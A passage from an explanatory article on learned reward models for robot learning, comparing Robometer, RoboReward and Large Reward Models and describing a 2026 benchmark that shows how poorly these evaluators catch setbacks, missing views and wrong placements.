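| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The results on successful videos, in the first column, barely change, so a test on those videos alone would not have shown the improvement. With only progress labels, a failed attempt ended with nearly the same score as a successful one.

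On a real robot arm, training with Robometer's rewards raised a pretrained policy's success rate from 20 to 85 percent in at most 45 minutes. With rewards from RoboReward's smaller model, the policy reached only 55 percent, partly because the model often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20 to 70 percent with Robometer but stayed at 20 percent with RoboReward. Robometer also detected when an attempt had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene.

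The model gets no touch information, so it may not detect a weak grip until the object falls. It also uses only a few frames of each video, which limits its memory of important events in long tasks.

### Large Reward Models and a gentler use of scores

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, derived all their labels from frame order. They took videos from 24 sources: 20 collections from real robots, two of people handling objects, and two from simulators. They drew 11 frames from each video and labelled them in order from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They then trained three separate evaluators from the same vision-language model. One predicts progress in tenths, another predicts whether the task is complete, and the third predicts which of two frames is closer to the goal.

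In simulation, further training with the progress score raised the starting policy's success rate only slightly, from 55.6 to 58.9 percent. Training with the simulator's own reward, which uses information a camera can't provide, reached 60.7 percent. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, and results varied by two or three points between evaluation runs, so the 3.3-point improvement is weak evidence that the progress score helped. Training with the sum of the three rewards did worse than training with any one of them alone.

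The evaluators are also slow, which limits how researchers can use them. A progress estimate took about 0.36 seconds, so the researchers requested one only every ten steps. A comparison took about 7 seconds because the model first writes a short explanation, and a person can usually compare faster than that.

On real robots, Wu and colleagues used the scores to choose training data instead of rewarding each action. They recorded 60 attempts per task and scored selected frames. They discarded the worst attempts, included several copies of each of the best, and cut others off shortly after their highest score. The robot then trained on this data. The table gives success in 60 trials per task.

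| Task | Starting policy | Attempts chosen by the original vision-language model | Attempts chosen by the trained progress model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Can onto a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Opening a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Tissue out of a box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The trained model helped on all four tasks. The original model did better on the tissue task but made the robot worse on two others, so a team that tested only the tissue task would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

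### How well do these models judge real robots?

Developers' results for their own models are hard to compare because they use different robots, tasks and starting policies. In November 2026, Guoqiang Liang and colleagues published a common test alongside their survey. They sorted 114 methods by what each one assesses. Twelve detect whether a task has succeeded or predict whether it will fail, 29 estimate how far along it is, and 23 compare the quality of states, actions or attempts. Another 26 estimate the current stage, the time left or the reward still to come, and 24 do several of these things.

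The test has 1,117 videos of five types of real robot doing 52 tasks. All the failures happened naturally while trained policies ran. Annotators marked when a robot completed part of a task, failed or undid earlier work, and a set of rules turned these events into a score that can fall as well as rise. The researchers ran 27 evaluators on the videos. Most were robotic reward models, and the rest were mainly general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

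The best evaluators were good at ranking whole attempts by their final scores. In 28 tasks where some attempts got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest score to the most complete attempt 85 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for a random choice. Final scores also helped pick out successful attempts. All of the top tenth of attempts by Robometer's scores were full successes, as were 93 percent of the top tenth by RoboReward's, compared with 47 percent for a random selection.

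Moment-by-moment scores were much less reliable. The task score, checked once a second, changed 17,381 times, and 1,702 of those changes were setbacks. The table shows results for some of the evaluators. Flora-Rewarder and VLAC-Cut are robotic reward models, and the last row is a control that doesn't use the video and only counts time.

| Evaluator | Orders finished attempts correctly (1 is perfect) | Setbacks it detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
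|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, shown the whole video | 0.65 | 24% | 70% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| Robometer | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward, smaller model | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.26 | 27% | 28% |
| Elapsed time | 0 | 0% | None reported |

About half of the setbacks depend on a labelling rule that gives temporary credit while the robot is attempting something and withdraws it if the attempt fails. An evaluator that never gave this credit would have none to withdraw, but the test would still count a missed setback.

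Other setbacks leave less room for dispute. There were 704 after a drop or a failed release, and the general-purpose models detected only 12 to 39 percent of them when shown whole videos. Objects put in the wrong place were even harder to detect, and the same models caught 4 to 35 percent of these errors when comparing one moment with the next. Unlike a falling object, a product placed neatly in the wrong basket looks like progress to anyone who hasn't checked the instruction.

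In one video, a robot putting books away knocks over the whole shelf. The researchers plotted scores from nine evaluators. Five of the scores dropped almost to zero, and two ended higher than before the accident.

The scores tended to follow elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. Among 131 attempts that included a setback or ended unfinished, this was true of most attempts for 17 of the 27 evaluators. The typical difference was small, however, because time and progress usually rise together. For the same reason, the common test of whether scores rise during a successful video is a poor one, since a score based only on elapsed time would pass it perfectly.

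Another problem was that some videos didn't show enough of the task to judge it. In one successful attempt, a robot put a bottle opener in a drawer, but its wrist camera showed only the front of the drawer. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front camera's video and 0.04 from the wrist camera's. Another 22 videos showed nothing of the task, but when asked whether each step in them moved the task forwards or backwards, six of the seven general-purpose models still answered "forwards" for 55 to 99 percent of the steps.

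None of the 27 evaluators could signal that the decisive view was missing. For the general-purpose models, this is partly because the researchers told them to give a direction or a number every time. The test doesn't show whether these models would have noticed the problem if they had been allowed to say so.

An engineer can already use the best evaluators to pick good attempts from a collection, as Wu and colleagues did. Training a robot directly on the evaluators' rewards is riskier, as the drawer task showed. Larger models alone may not fix this, since within each family of robotic reward models in the test, the larger version did about as well as the smaller one.

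### Where the knowledge went

An engineer who uses Robometer doesn't have to know what a good grasp looks like. Much of that knowledge comes from pretraining. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues replaced the pretrained vision-language model with a different network and trained it on the same million trajectories, the score for ordering attempts fell from 0.64 to 0.01.

Training a pretrained model on other robot tasks helps further. The same researchers trained both Robometer and the vision-language model it is built on with the same set of about 11,000 robot successes and failures. Robometer then scored 0.80 at ranking attempts, while the plain vision-language model scored 0.10. The difference came from Robometer's earlier training.

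People also put knowledge into the training data. They operated the robots in the demonstrations and scored the attempts in RoboArena. Robometer's developers watched ten videos from each source to find out when the task ended, because operators sometimes kept recording after finishing. RoboReward's grades follow a written rubric in which a 4 means the robot missed one minor requirement, and deciding what counts as minor takes judgment.

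Even automatic labels involve a decision about what matters. Labelling frames by elapsed time counts every second of a demonstration equally. If a person spends six seconds reaching for a cup and one second gripping it, reaching counts for six times as much progress as gripping. To change this, the developers would have to relabel the videos and retrain the model.

### What a new task still costs

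At best, a person can now specify the reward for a new task in one sentence. For the real-arm tests with Robometer, the researchers wrote no formula and collected no judgments. They still needed a camera with a clear view, a person to reset the scene, and a starting policy that already succeeded one time in five. They also had to watch 20 trials to find out whether the robot had improved, because the reward model's own scores can't establish that.

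A team also has to label some attempts by hand to check whether the evaluator scores the team's task accurately, even if its average results are good. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5's error ranged from 0.28 of a grade on one robot dataset to 1.37 grades on another, and their own best model's error also varied widely.

Tasks that need precise monitoring can take far more work. Wang and colleagues recorded 3,156 episodes, more than 15 hours of robot operation, for two tasks: handling parcels, and scanning and storing medicine bottles. Annotators marked the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong. The resulting model tracked progress better than an earlier one that also uses labelled stages.

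The designers still had to define progress. They gave each stage a fixed share of the total and wrote a rule for mistakes. During a mistake, progress falls as fast as it had been rising, but never below zero. If a robot has reached 0.40 and is gaining 0.005 per frame when it drops a bottle, a 30-frame mistake brings it down to 0.25. The size of this 0.15 loss comes from the designers' rule, not from anything in the recording. They chose that rule much as an engineer chooses the penalty for a stumble.
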